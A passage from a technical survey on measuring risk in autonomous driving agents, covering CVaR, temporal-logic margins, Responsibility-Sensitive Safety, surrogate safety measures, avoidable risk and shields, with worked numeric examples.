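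CVaR_β(Z) = the minimum over all numbers a of a + E[max(Z − a, 0)] / (1 − β),

where E stands for the expected value. For agent C at β = 0.8, the minimum occurs at a = −4. The costs of the two worst drives, −1 and 2, exceed this by 3 and 6, so the formula gives −4 + (0.9 / 0.2) = 0.5. The next table turns the costs back into margins, so higher is better.

| Summary | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
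| Average margin | 8.2 | 5 |
| Where the worst fifth begins (VaR) | 4 | 5 |
| Average over the worst fifth (CVaR) | −0.5 | 5 |
| Worst drive | −2 | 5 |

C keeps further away than D on average, but in its worst fifth of drives it breaks the rule by an average of half a metre, while D never breaks it. If C's worst margin were −20 instead of −2, its average margin would still be 6.4, higher than D's. The VaR would remain 4 because it doesn't depend on margins beyond the cut-off, but the average over the worst fifth would drop to −9.5.

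Many papers describe CVaR as the average of everything at or beyond the VaR, which is correct only for continuous distributions. For agent C, this average includes the drive with a margin of 4 and gives 1 instead of −0.5. Papers also differ in what β means. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the share in the tail, while Lindemann and colleagues use it for the share outside the tail, so their CVaR at level 0.8 is the survey's CVaR at level 0.2.

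Akella and colleagues place these tail measures between two older approaches. In their example, a rescue robot crossing rubble may find no acceptable path if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average may lead it to take a path that occasionally ends the mission.

### What a measure of risk should satisfy

Artzner and colleagues, working on financial risk, proposed four conditions for what they called a coherent risk measure. Let R be the measure and X and Y be two random costs.

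- Monotonicity: if X is never greater than Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Translation: adding a fixed cost c adds c to the risk, so R(X + c) = R(X) + c.
- Scaling: multiplying all costs by b ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by b.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

CVaR meets all four conditions, while VaR fails subadditivity. Suppose a route has two junctions, each with an independent 4% chance of £1,000 of damage. At level 0.95, the VaR of each junction is zero, because more than 95% of drives pass it undamaged. The chance of damage somewhere on the route is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR of the whole route is £1,000. A regulator who used VaR to check each junction separately would find no risk, even though the whole route fails the same check. The CVaR is £800 for each junction and £1,032 for the route, so checking the junctions separately would reveal the risk.

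These conditions apply to the summary, so they can't fix a poorly designed cost function. If a traffic jam counts as a near miss under the margin, the CVaR will measure the worst fifth of traffic jams.

### The risk of violating a specification

Lindemann and colleagues combine the two steps. They start with an STL formula for what the system should do and treat the trajectory as random, which makes the margin random too. They define the system's risk as R(−ρ), where ρ is the margin and R is a risk measure such as VaR or CVaR. For a trajectory that satisfies the formula, the margin is at most the distance to violating it, so if R is monotone, R(−ρ) is at least the risk of being too close to failure.

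To estimate the VaR from N independent runs, they sort the costs and bound the sampling error in the same way as for a sampled crash probability. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the margin of error is 5.1 percentage points, so the lower and upper bounds on the VaR at level 0.85 are the 79.9th and 90.1st percentiles of the sampled costs.

They tested four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn at 20 km/h in the driving simulator CARLA. The starting position and the steering varied at random over 1,000 runs per network. The formula required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path. Two networks worked reasonably well. One had learned by imitating an existing controller, and the other used a barrier function, a learned function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the cost in metres, so smaller values are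 better.

| | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that satisfied the formula | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Expected cost | −0.61 to −0.25 | −0.74 to −0.38 |
| VaR at level 0.85 | −0.26 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.14 |
| CVaR at level 0.85 | −2.35 to 1.44 | −1.97 to 1.82 |

Lindemann and colleagues conclude that the barrier network is better on average but has the worse tail, and so prefer the imitation network. The evidence for the tail is stronger than for the average, because the two networks' ranges for the VaR don't overlap, while those for the expected cost do. The bounds on the CVaR are too wide to be useful. They cut all costs off at 1.25, so an upper bound of 1.44 excludes nothing. Without the allowance for error, the CVaR estimates are about −0.09 for the imitation network and 0.29 for the barrier network, which favours the imitation network, as the VaR does.

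They also report upper bounds for the VaR at level 0.95, but that takes about 1,060 runs, and they used 1,000. Adding 5.1 percentage points to 95% gives more than 100%, so by their own formula the bound should be infinite. Estimates of the worst few per cent need a lot of data because most runs provide little information about them.

The ranking also depends on the formula. When Lindemann and colleagues applied the 2.25-metre limit only after the first ten seconds, the barrier network satisfied it in all 1,000 runs. Its upper bound for the VaR at level 0.85 fell to −0.94, compared with −0.17 for the imitation network. The barrier network's worst results had come from the start of the drive, while it was still correcting its position.

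### When rules conflict

A driving agent has many rules to follow and sometimes can't follow them all. If a single STL formula joins the rules with "and", the score is the lowest margin of any rule. A car that swerves out of its lane to avoid a pedestrian could then get the same score as a car that swerves for no reason.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps the rules separate, each with its own cost, and ranks some above others while leaving some pairs unranked. Earlier work already did this to judge drives after the fact. The paper adds a risk measure R and a threshold γ for each rule, so that a planner can compare trajectories while other people's reactions are still uncertain. A trajectory's score on a rule is max(R(cost) − γ, 0), so all risks up to the threshold count as equally acceptable. One trajectory is at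 least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. This ordering never produces a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, because they may think the car is giving way. The cost of a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

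| The car's choice | Chance that someone steps out | Collision cost if they do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| brakes hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| moves 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

On average, slowing gently is riskier than keeping speed, but in the worst case it is less risky. Under CVaR, the order switches when the tail covers less than about 0.13% of outcomes.

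Avoiding pedestrians has the highest priority, followed by staying in lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, and neither outranks the other. With the VaR at level 0.999 and a threshold of zero, keeping speed is the best choice, because the VaR ignores a 0.1% chance of a collision and the car breaks no other rule. At a stricter level, the car should brake hard or, if the designer tolerates a metre's deviation from the lane, move sideways. Slowing gently is best if the designer uses the worst case, accepts a collision cost of 175 but not 225, and doesn't tolerate the deviation. Depending on the designer's choices, each of these four reasonable-looking ways of driving past the same pedestrians can be the least risky or very nearly the most risky.

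The older rulebook is easier to use for searching recordings, because a recording shows what the pedestrians did. The risk-aware version requires the probabilities in the table, which are invented in this example.

### Searching for new near misses

A library of recordings may contain few near misses, or none of the kind that matters. With a simulator, a program can search for more. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the standard method, falsification, as an optimisation problem. The program varies the starting state and the inputs, such as how hard the car in front brakes, to make the margin as low as possible. A run with a margin below zero is a counterexample, meaning that the system violates the formula. Runs with a margin just above zero are near misses.

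The margin helps because the program can use it to check whether the search is getting closer to a failure. A true-or-false result can't distinguish a run with a margin of 19 from one with a margin of 1. The search is still hard because nested minimums and maximums make the margin change abruptly, and most programs rely on trial and error guided by earlier results.

Müller and colleagues applied this to an agent that had learned to steer a ship towards a goal. The formula expressed the rules for giving way at sea. Whenever a lasting encounter with another ship arises, the agent must change course noticeably within a set time and then remove the danger of collision. The program controlled the other ship, but that ship had to obey its own rules, so the program couldn't force a violation by steering it recklessly.

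A rule of the form "if … then" is satisfied when its condition never occurs, so a ship that never meets another one satisfies the rule for giving way. The same is true in the running example of the formula G(gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap > 15), which means "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, it exceeds 15 within two steps". Clip A has a margin of 5, because the car got close and then dropped back to 20 metres. Clip B has a margin of 14 because the car never got close. Müller and colleagues therefore ran the search in two stages, first bringing the ships towards an encounter and only then trying to lower the margin for giving way.

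| | Random scenes | Scenes from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the rules applied to the ordinary agent | 21.0% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary agent's compliance in those scenes | 78.3% | 35.9% |
| Compliance of agents trained on such searches | 89.2–90.0% | 71.7–73.3% |

The ordinary agent complied in 95.7% of random scenes, but that figure includes scenes without an encounter, which makes the agent look much safer than it was. Retraining brought an improvement, but the retrained agents reached their goal in only 44.3% to 46.7% of random scenes, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary agent.

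The retrained agents' scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated, because Müller and colleagues drew its scenes from the pools used to train them. But the retrained agents also did better on random scenes, which this overlap can't explain. The scenes in the column show what can go wrong, but the program selected them for difficulty, so 35.9% doesn't measure how often the ordinary agent would obey the rules at sea.

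A search that only minimises the margin will go past near misses to crashes, including crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies near misses directly. For a car that cuts in, the formula requires a gap that violates a safe-distance rule, no collision, and enough time for the car behind to respond. The program first adjusts the path of the car cutting in, assuming that the car behind does not react, and then works out a response for the car behind. When the program adjusted both cars at once, the car cutting in hit the non-reacting car in 41% of attempts, compared with at most 1% when it adjusted them in sequence.

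Zeng and colleagues then gave the scenes to two learned driving programs, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner. Both failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than on the original scenes. A failure meant causing a collision or leaving the road. The formula also lets the user set how severe the near miss is. In a harder version of the cut-in, the other car braked to a standstill after changing lanes, and the car behind needed to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop in time. Flow Planner failed in 58% of these scenes, compared with 9% of the milder ones, and Diffusion Planner failed in 15%, compared with 2%.

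## Risk as breach of a safety rule

Someone must write a formula before a margin can measure how far a clip is from breaking it. Driving has gone further than any other field in writing "dangerous" as a formula. Its best-known attempts are a number called time to collision and a set of rules for how closely a careful driver may follow another vehicle.

### Time to collision

Crashes on most roads are too rare to study, so safety researchers use surrogate safety measures, which are computed from ordinary traffic and should be worse where crashes are more likely. One such measure is time to collision, introduced by Hayward in 1972, which is the time until two cars would collide if both kept their present speed and course. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed.

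At step 4 of clip A in the running example, the gap is 6 metres and has just shrunk by 6, which gives a time to collision of about one step. In clip B, the time to collision never falls below about eight steps. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of driving scenarios for testing AI systems, uses the lowest value in each drive and sets thresholds of 0.5 seconds for "unsafe" and 1 second for a near miss. If a step lasts one second, clip A is on the border of a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely and that there is no agreed threshold except at very low values.

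Another problem with time to collision, as *SevDiff* (2026) notes, is that it is undefined whenever the rear car isn't closing in, which is the case for most car-following. When a shrinking gap stops shrinking, the cars are at their closest but have the same speed, so the measure is undefined. *SevDiff* uses the inverse instead (closing speed divided by gap, or zero if the gap isn't shrinking). The inverse is always defined, but for a car that sits 6 metres behind another at a steady 20 metres per second it is zero, the same as for an empty road.

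### The safe following distance

That steady car is dangerous because of what would happen if the car in front braked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a rule based on this kind of hypothetical. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. They wanted a rule because testing safety statistically would take too long. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its software.

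They also rejected a rule that a car must never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it and could avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS instead formalises the duty of care from tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For example, a careful driver keeps far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected.

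The formula for this distance assumes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, may speed up during that time, and then brakes at no less than a set minimum rate. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, a for the rear car's acceleration while it reacts, and b_r and b_f for the two braking rates, the safe distance is

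d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at step 4 of each clip, where the gap is smallest. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The table gives the result for two assumptions about the rear car's brakes.

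| Part of the formula | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 10 m | 10 m |
| Extra distance from speeding up | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 27.6 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 25 m | 25 m |
| Safe distance | 40.4 m | 12.8 m |

The gap is 6 metres in clip A and 24 metres in clip B. Both clips breach the safe distance with the weaker brakes, but only clip A does with the stronger ones. The same recording of clip B stops counting as a breach once the assumed braking rate exceeds about 5.7 m/s².

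The safe distance shrinks in a traffic jam, unlike a fixed limit on the gap. If both cars are moving at 2 metres per second, the safe distance is 2.1 metres even with the weaker brakes, so a 6-metre gap is safe.

### Dangerous situations and proper responses

In RSS, a situation between two cars is dangerous if they are closer than the safe distance both lengthways and sideways. A car in a dangerous situation breaks the rule only if it fails to respond properly, because another driver may have caused the danger. For a car behind another, the proper response is to accelerate no more than permitted during the reaction time, then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again.

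Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly will never run into the car in front, if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. A crash can only follow a dangerous situation, the car was at a safe distance just before the situation became dangerous, and the safe distance is defined as long enough for the proper response to prevent a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of RSS, with separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

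Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the rules into signal temporal logic, the logic for measured quantities. Their formula for following another car, reduced here to the rear car's duties and the weaker brakes, is

G((safe ∧ X ¬safe) → X(safe R[0,0.5) (acc ≤ 2) ∧ safe R[0.5,∞) (acc ≤ −4))).

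The predicate "safe" is true when the gap exceeds the safe distance, and acc is the rear car's acceleration. The operator R ("release") requires its second condition to hold until the first comes true. Whenever the gap goes from safe to unsafe, the rear car must accelerate by at most 2 m/s² for half a second and then brake by at least 4 m/s². Both requirements end if the gap becomes safe again.

This gives a person searching recordings two queries. F ¬safe finds clips in which the agent was ever too close, and the negation of the long formula finds only those in which it then failed to respond. If another car cuts in 6 metres ahead and the agent brakes as required, the clip matches the first query but not the second. For both queries, a program can compute "safe" from the recorded positions and speeds once somebody has chosen ρ, a, b_r and b_f.

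The long formula applies only after a change from safe to unsafe. If clip B is a steady drive at about 20 metres per second and we assume the weaker brakes, the agent is too close from the first step, so the change never occurs and the clip satisfies the formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a clause for cars that start in danger. With that clause, the agent in clip B breaks the rule because it never brakes hard, even though most people would call the drive uneventful.

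In 29 recorded motorway scenes with human drivers, about 5.9% of the monitored trajectories violated the rules, or 12.3% with the clause for dangerous starts included. In 190 of the 220 violations of the part about following distance, the rear car braked too gently. In one case, a car changed lanes in front of another, and the driver behind then never braked at the required 4 m/s². The margin was −7, which the program traced to the braking condition. If the margin is in m/s², the driver was accelerating at 3 m/s² when the rule required braking at 4 m/s².

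These percentages depend heavily on the chosen parameter values. In one busy scene, Hekmatnejad and colleagues counted between 20 and 902 violations across nine combinations of values. With their standard accelerations, raising the assumed reaction time from 0.5 to 2 seconds increased the count from 204 to 606, so the human drivers look well behaved only if we assume that they react quickly.

The follow-up paper *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) applies the rules only to the tested car. This version is better suited to finding an agent's own risky behaviour, since the earlier formula also counts a violation when the front car brakes too hard.

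### Reasonable conduct and normal events

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the values are assumptions about how other people may behave, and want regulators to set them. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example with weaker brakes would be 65 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the resulting line as separating assertive driving, which RSS permits, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. Where that line falls depends on what a society accepts.

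This resembles the normic account, on which a crash is a low risk if it would call for a special explanation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that a proper response only has to work when other vehicles behave within a prescribed range. If a car keeps its distance and responds properly but still hits the car in front, something outside that range must have happened.

RSS resembles the normic account only loosely, though, because it is about what drivers may fairly expect of one another rather than what would be normal given the evidence. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² on an open motorway has usually seen something alarming, so the braking calls for an explanation, yet RSS requires the car behind to be ready for it. Tailgating may be so common that nobody asks why it happens, but RSS still forbids it.

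Like the normic account, RSS has trouble adding up small risks, because a car checks its distance to each neighbour separately. This is sound when the assumptions hold, since the proof then rules out a crash with any neighbour, but each extra neighbour is another driver who might violate them.

### Lawful but dangerous, unlawful but harmless

RSS is one of several attempts to turn traffic rules into formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) builds the RSS distance into formulas for the critical situations in an international testing standard. In *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll use LTLf to express rules such as keeping a safe distance and taking turns when two lanes merge. They check the rules with finite automata, which ASQ-IT also uses for its queries. An "always"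 rule stays broken once a car has broken it, so they reset the automaton after each violation to count later ones. They also rank the rules so that a planner can prioritise avoiding collisions.

A search for broken rules will still miss some dangerous driving. Suppose a regulator assumes that cars can brake at 8 m/s², but the agent's car has worn tyres and manages only 4. At step 4 of clip B, the agent is 24 metres behind the other car and obeys the rule, which requires 12.8. If the car in front now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, leaving the agent 49 metres to stop when it needs at least 60. The agent was therefore driving dangerously before the emergency began, even though it was obeying the rule. A search for speeding would likewise miss a car driving at exactly a fixed limit in thick fog.

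The search will also return harmless driving, such as going slightly over the limit on an empty motorway, where there is almost nothing to hit. *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) makes some allowance for this. Its rule is that a car which goes too slow, or exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, must return to the permitted range within a set time. However, the printed formula joins the conditions for fast and slow cars with "or". A speeding car isn't also too slow, so it satisfies the slow-car condition by default, and no drive can break the rule. Joining the two conditions with "and" would fix this.

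Even the corrected formula would forbid long spells of speeding on an empty road. RSS does better here, because its rule about following distance applies only when there is a car to follow. But the uneventful clip B still breaks that rule under the weaker-brakes assumption, because the following distance itself is unsafe. Someone who wants breaches that nearly caused a collision can combine the two approaches, for example by asking for clips that break the rule and also have a time to collision below 2 seconds.

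### Whether the measures agree

Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and found no surrogate measure that is valid everywhere. Ordinary time to collision suits cars in the same lane. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. This value is known only after the event, which Salah and colleagues count as a weakness, but that doesn't matter when searching recordings. An older review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), likewise offers a procedure for checking which metrics suit a given application.

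*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four such measures pick out real danger in two American collections of everyday driving. 100-Car contributed crashes and near-crashes, and SHRP2 contributed only crashes. The scores in the table show how well each measure avoids false alarms when its threshold is low enough to catch at least 80% of the dangerous events. A score of 100 means no false alarms.

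| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, extended to sideways movement | 86.8 | 52.0 |
| Time advantage (time between two cars passing the same point) | 89.2 | 62.5 |
| Emergency index (how hard a driver must brake or swerve) | 90.3 | 57.5 |
| Unusually small gap for the circumstances | 88.3 | 85.6 |

The measures are within four points of one another on the first collection but more than thirty points apart on the second, where the emergency index drops from first place to third. A developer who looked only at the first might conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters. The 100-Car scores are probably too high, because Li and colleagues left any sequence with more than gentle braking out of the safe examples. The measure that held up best compares each gap with the gaps that drivers usually keep in similar conditions. Li and colleagues point out that it can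 mistake unusual but safe driving for dangerous driving, and can miss danger in common driving.

Some of the disagreement comes from the assumption that cars will keep moving as they are now. *HERMES* (2026) notes that time to collision can raise a false alarm when a driver is already taking evasive action, and can miss a hazard that doesn't yet show in the cars' movements. Small errors in measured positions can also change the result substantially. A simulator with exact coordinates avoids these measurement errors, but not the problems caused by the assumption.

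### Whether people agree with the measures

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people clips of motorway driving and collected 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip. They used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell, on a scale from 0 to 10.

In one clip, a car followed another closely throughout, and in another, the car in front braked suddenly. Estimated risk peaked at similar levels, 5.4 for the close following and 5.1 for the braking. Time to collision would probably differ sharply between the clips, because a car following at a steady distance is hardly closing in at all. People evidently see danger in close following, which RSS also classes as dangerous. Averaged over the whole clip, the estimated risk was 5.4 for the close following but only 2.8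 for the braking, so a query based only on peak risk would treat two quite different clips as nearly the same.

He and colleagues also predicted the estimated curves from the cars' movements. On events left out of its training data, a neural network had an average error of 0.51 points, while two existing physics-based models of perceived risk had errors of 1.62 and 2.12, even when fitted to the same data. The study didn't test time to collision or RSS directly. The result doesn't show that the simpler models are worse at predicting crashes, because the curves are reconstructed from ratings and a flexible network has an advantage in matching them.

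The network relied on different cues as perceived risk rose and fell, which may explain why a single formula doesn't work well. When risk was rising, its predictions depended more on closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision. At medium risk, such cues accounted for 58% of the network's reliance on its inputs when risk was rising, compared with 43% when it was stable. When risk was falling, the size of the gap and the cars' speeds became more important. Time to collision and a safe distance may each capture part of what people respond to, at different moments of the same clip.

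People also differ in how risky they find the same scene. *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) cites evidence that gender, age and driving experience significantly affect this judgment. Even if a measure matched the average rating of two thousand viewers, a search using it could return clips that the person searching considers safe.

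## Risky situations and risky choices

Neither the margin nor the time to collision shows whether the agent or another driver caused the danger. RSS distinguishes these cases by prescribing a proper response, but only in situations its rules cover. With crash probabilities, we can distinguish them for any state and action.

### Avoidable risk

The avoidable risk of an action is its crash probability minus that of the safest action available in the same state. The table shows this calculation for two invented states.

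| | Room to brake | Lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability if the agent stays close | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crash probability if it eases off | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Crash probability if it brakes | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Avoidable risk of staying close | 0.23 | 0 |

An agent that stays close has a 25% chance of crashing, whether it has room to brake or a lorry close behind. If it has room, braking would cut that chance to 2%, so staying close adds 23 percentage points of avoidable risk. If a lorry is close behind, braking only replaces the risk of one crash with an equal risk of another. The agent is then in danger, but it takes no avoidable risk whatever it does.

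*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts states in a similar way to explain the decisions of a shield, a program that blocks an agent's most dangerous actions. A state is "safe" if every action's risk is within a chosen limit, "critical" if only some actions are within it, and "dangerous" if none is, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. With a limit of 0.1, the state with room to brake is critical and the one with the lorry is dangerous. In a two-lane version of the highway simulator, the shield was a lookup table with 3,553 entries, but a decision tree with nine nodes could sort the states. A tree that small could give a search tool readable conditions for "dangerous", though Rieder and colleagues measured only tree size, not whether people understand the trees.

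The definition also needs an assumption about what the agent does next. Rieder and colleagues assume that it acts as safely as possible from then on. In the "tight" state from the earlier model, always braking gives a crash probability of 0.04. Keeping speed once has a 0.18 chance of an immediate crash and a 0.7 chance of leaving the car in "tight", so doing that and then always braking gives 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.208. The avoidable risk of keeping speed once is therefore 0.208 − 0.04 = 0.168. If we instead assume that the agent brakes only half the time afterwards, the avoidable risk is 0.21, because it now includes some of the risk from later actions. The first assumption is better for finding the step at which the agent went wrong.

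That step can come before the frame that looks worst. Suppose that at step 3 of clip A, braking has a crash probability of 0.02. The agent keeps its speed instead and reaches step 4, where even braking has a crash probability of 0.15. The avoidable risk is 0.13 at step 3 and, if the agent then brakes, zero at step 4. A search by margin would select step 4, where the gap is smallest, and a clip that began there would make the agent look blameless.

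A developer can turn both ideas into labels for ASQ-IT's search program. The label "danger" could mark states in which even the safest action has a crash probability of at least 0.1, and "gamble" could mark steps with an avoidable risk of at least 0.1. Then F danger ∧ G¬gamble finds clips in which the agent was in danger at some point but never gambled, and F(gamble ∧ F danger) finds clips in which it gambled and was in danger at the same step or later.

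These labels are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) builds shields from limited data, which give a range for each probability. If staying close has a crash probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and braking has one between 0.01 and 0.05, the avoidable risk is between 0.05 and 0.29. A tool could then list the clips that are certainly gambles separately from those that may be.

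Some shields compare actions by ratio. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced one such shield, in which a single number sets how far an action may fall short of the safest one. A ratio treats a rise in crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 like a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, although the second rise is 2,500 times larger. This is a good reason to subtract the probabilities instead when looking for risky driving.

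### When small gambles add up

An agent can take a large risk in steps that each look acceptable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines the "incurred risk" of a path as the sum of the avoidable risks along it, each weighted by the probability of getting that far.

In one example, an agent passes three points, each with a 10% chance of disaster. It can avoid the hazard at the first two points but not at the third, so the safest policy fails with probability 0.1. Accepting the first hazard adds 0.09, since the agent would have survived the third hazard nine times out of ten. Accepting the second also adds 0.09, or 0.081 after weighting by the 90% chance of reaching it. The total, 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271, is the probability of failing at at least one of three 10% hazards. A rule that allows up to 0.1 of avoidable risk per step would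 permit both gambles, though together they nearly triple the chance of disaster.

The weights work better for evaluating a policy than a clip. If a clip depends on an unlikely sequence of events, its later gambles will have tiny weights, however bad they were. For ranking clips, a plain sum or the largest single gamble makes more sense.

A limit on the total also depends on choices the recording doesn't show. In another of Heck and colleagues' examples, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, and each place has a safe action and a fatal one. If the limit is a 50% chance of disaster, a policy may choose the fatal action in one place but not in both. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can keep every policy within such a limit without interfering with any policy that already respects it.

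### When the choice matters

HIGHLIGHTS, the program that some participants used in the second ASQ-IT study, selects clips by how much is at stake in the agent's choice. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a. Other researchers call this criticality. It is easy to mistake for risk, and *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) even gives the name "riskiness" to the gap between the best and worst action values.

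Suppose the only reward is −1 for a crash, with no discounting. In the state with room to brake, the actions are worth −0.25, −0.05 and −0.02, so the importance is 0.23. The importance doesn't depend on which action the agent chooses, so it is the same even if the agent brakes and takes no avoidable risk. With the lorry close behind, the importance is zero, although one drive in four ends in a crash. A search for high importance would therefore return careful braking but not the state with the lorry close behind.

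With this reward, an action's avoidable risk can't exceed the state's importance, provided both are calculated assuming the same behaviour afterwards. Importance could therefore serve as a first filter. But most rewards also cover things like speed. Amir and Amir's example of an important decision is whether to leave a highway, since missing the exit can cause a long delay.

The worst action can also distort the score, even if the agent would never take it. If the agent could swerve into a barrier, with a crash probability of 0.9, the importance would rise from 0.23 to 0.88. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and note that a badly trained agent may misjudge which states are important. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. This gap is 0.03 with or without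 the barrier. The original formula is still used, for example as a baseline in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell how often such scores are wrong without something to check them against. They define true criticality as the average reward an agent would lose if random actions replaced its own for n steps. In the state with room to brake, a single random action (n = 1) has an average crash probability of 0.107. The criticality is therefore 0.107 − 0.02 = 0.087 for an agent that brakes. It is 0.107 − 0.25 = −0.143 for an agent that stays close, because a random action would be an improvement. The measure is thus lowest for the choice that a search for risky driving should find.

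Grushin and colleagues designed their measure for deciding when a person should supervise an agent. It estimates how many random actions the agent could take at each moment without losing more than a set amount of reward. In the arcade game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell in the 5% of moments with the least room for error. This is useful to a supervisor, but it doesn't show that the agent chose badly at those moments.

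Viewers can also mistake skill for recklessness. Amir and Amir showed forty people videos of Pac-Man agents and asked which agent they would want to play for them. The best-trained agent averaged 3,826 points and the least-trained averaged 2,262. But when the videos covered only the start of play, participants often described the best-trained agent as risky, and one predicted that it would lose before the least-trained one. The best-trained agent may have taken real risks for more points, or it may have been able to escape from positions that would have trapped a weaker player. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but a measure of avoidable risk could.

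### Attitudes to risk

Economists often use "risk" to mean the spread of possible outcomes. An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average, risk-seeking if it prefers the gamble, and risk-neutral if it is indifferent. Suppose one route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 20 or 40 with equal probability. An agent that prefers the second route is risk-seeking about its arrival time, but if both roads are equally safe, its choice doesn't make a crash more likely.

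Conversely, an agent can risk a crash without being risk-seeking. Suppose that staying close earns 30 points by saving time but raises the crash probability by 0.23, and that the penalty for a crash is 100 points. The added risk loses the agent 23 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent stays close for an average gain of 7 points. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the same agent brakes. Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward, so a dangerous gamble often means that the developer set the penalty for crashing too low. Working out an agent's attitude to risk would require observing many such choices and knowing the rewards it was pursuing.

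### What the agent was aiming at

The faulty agent in the second ASQ-IT study tried to hit other cars. An agent in a hurry might take equally large avoidable risks, but most people would judge the two differently. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a test of intention that needs only a policy and a model of its surroundings. For an outcome such as a collision, a model checker computes three probabilities from a state: P under the agent's own policy, P_max under the policy most likely to bring the outcome about, and P_min under the policy least likely to. Two measures follow:

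- agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

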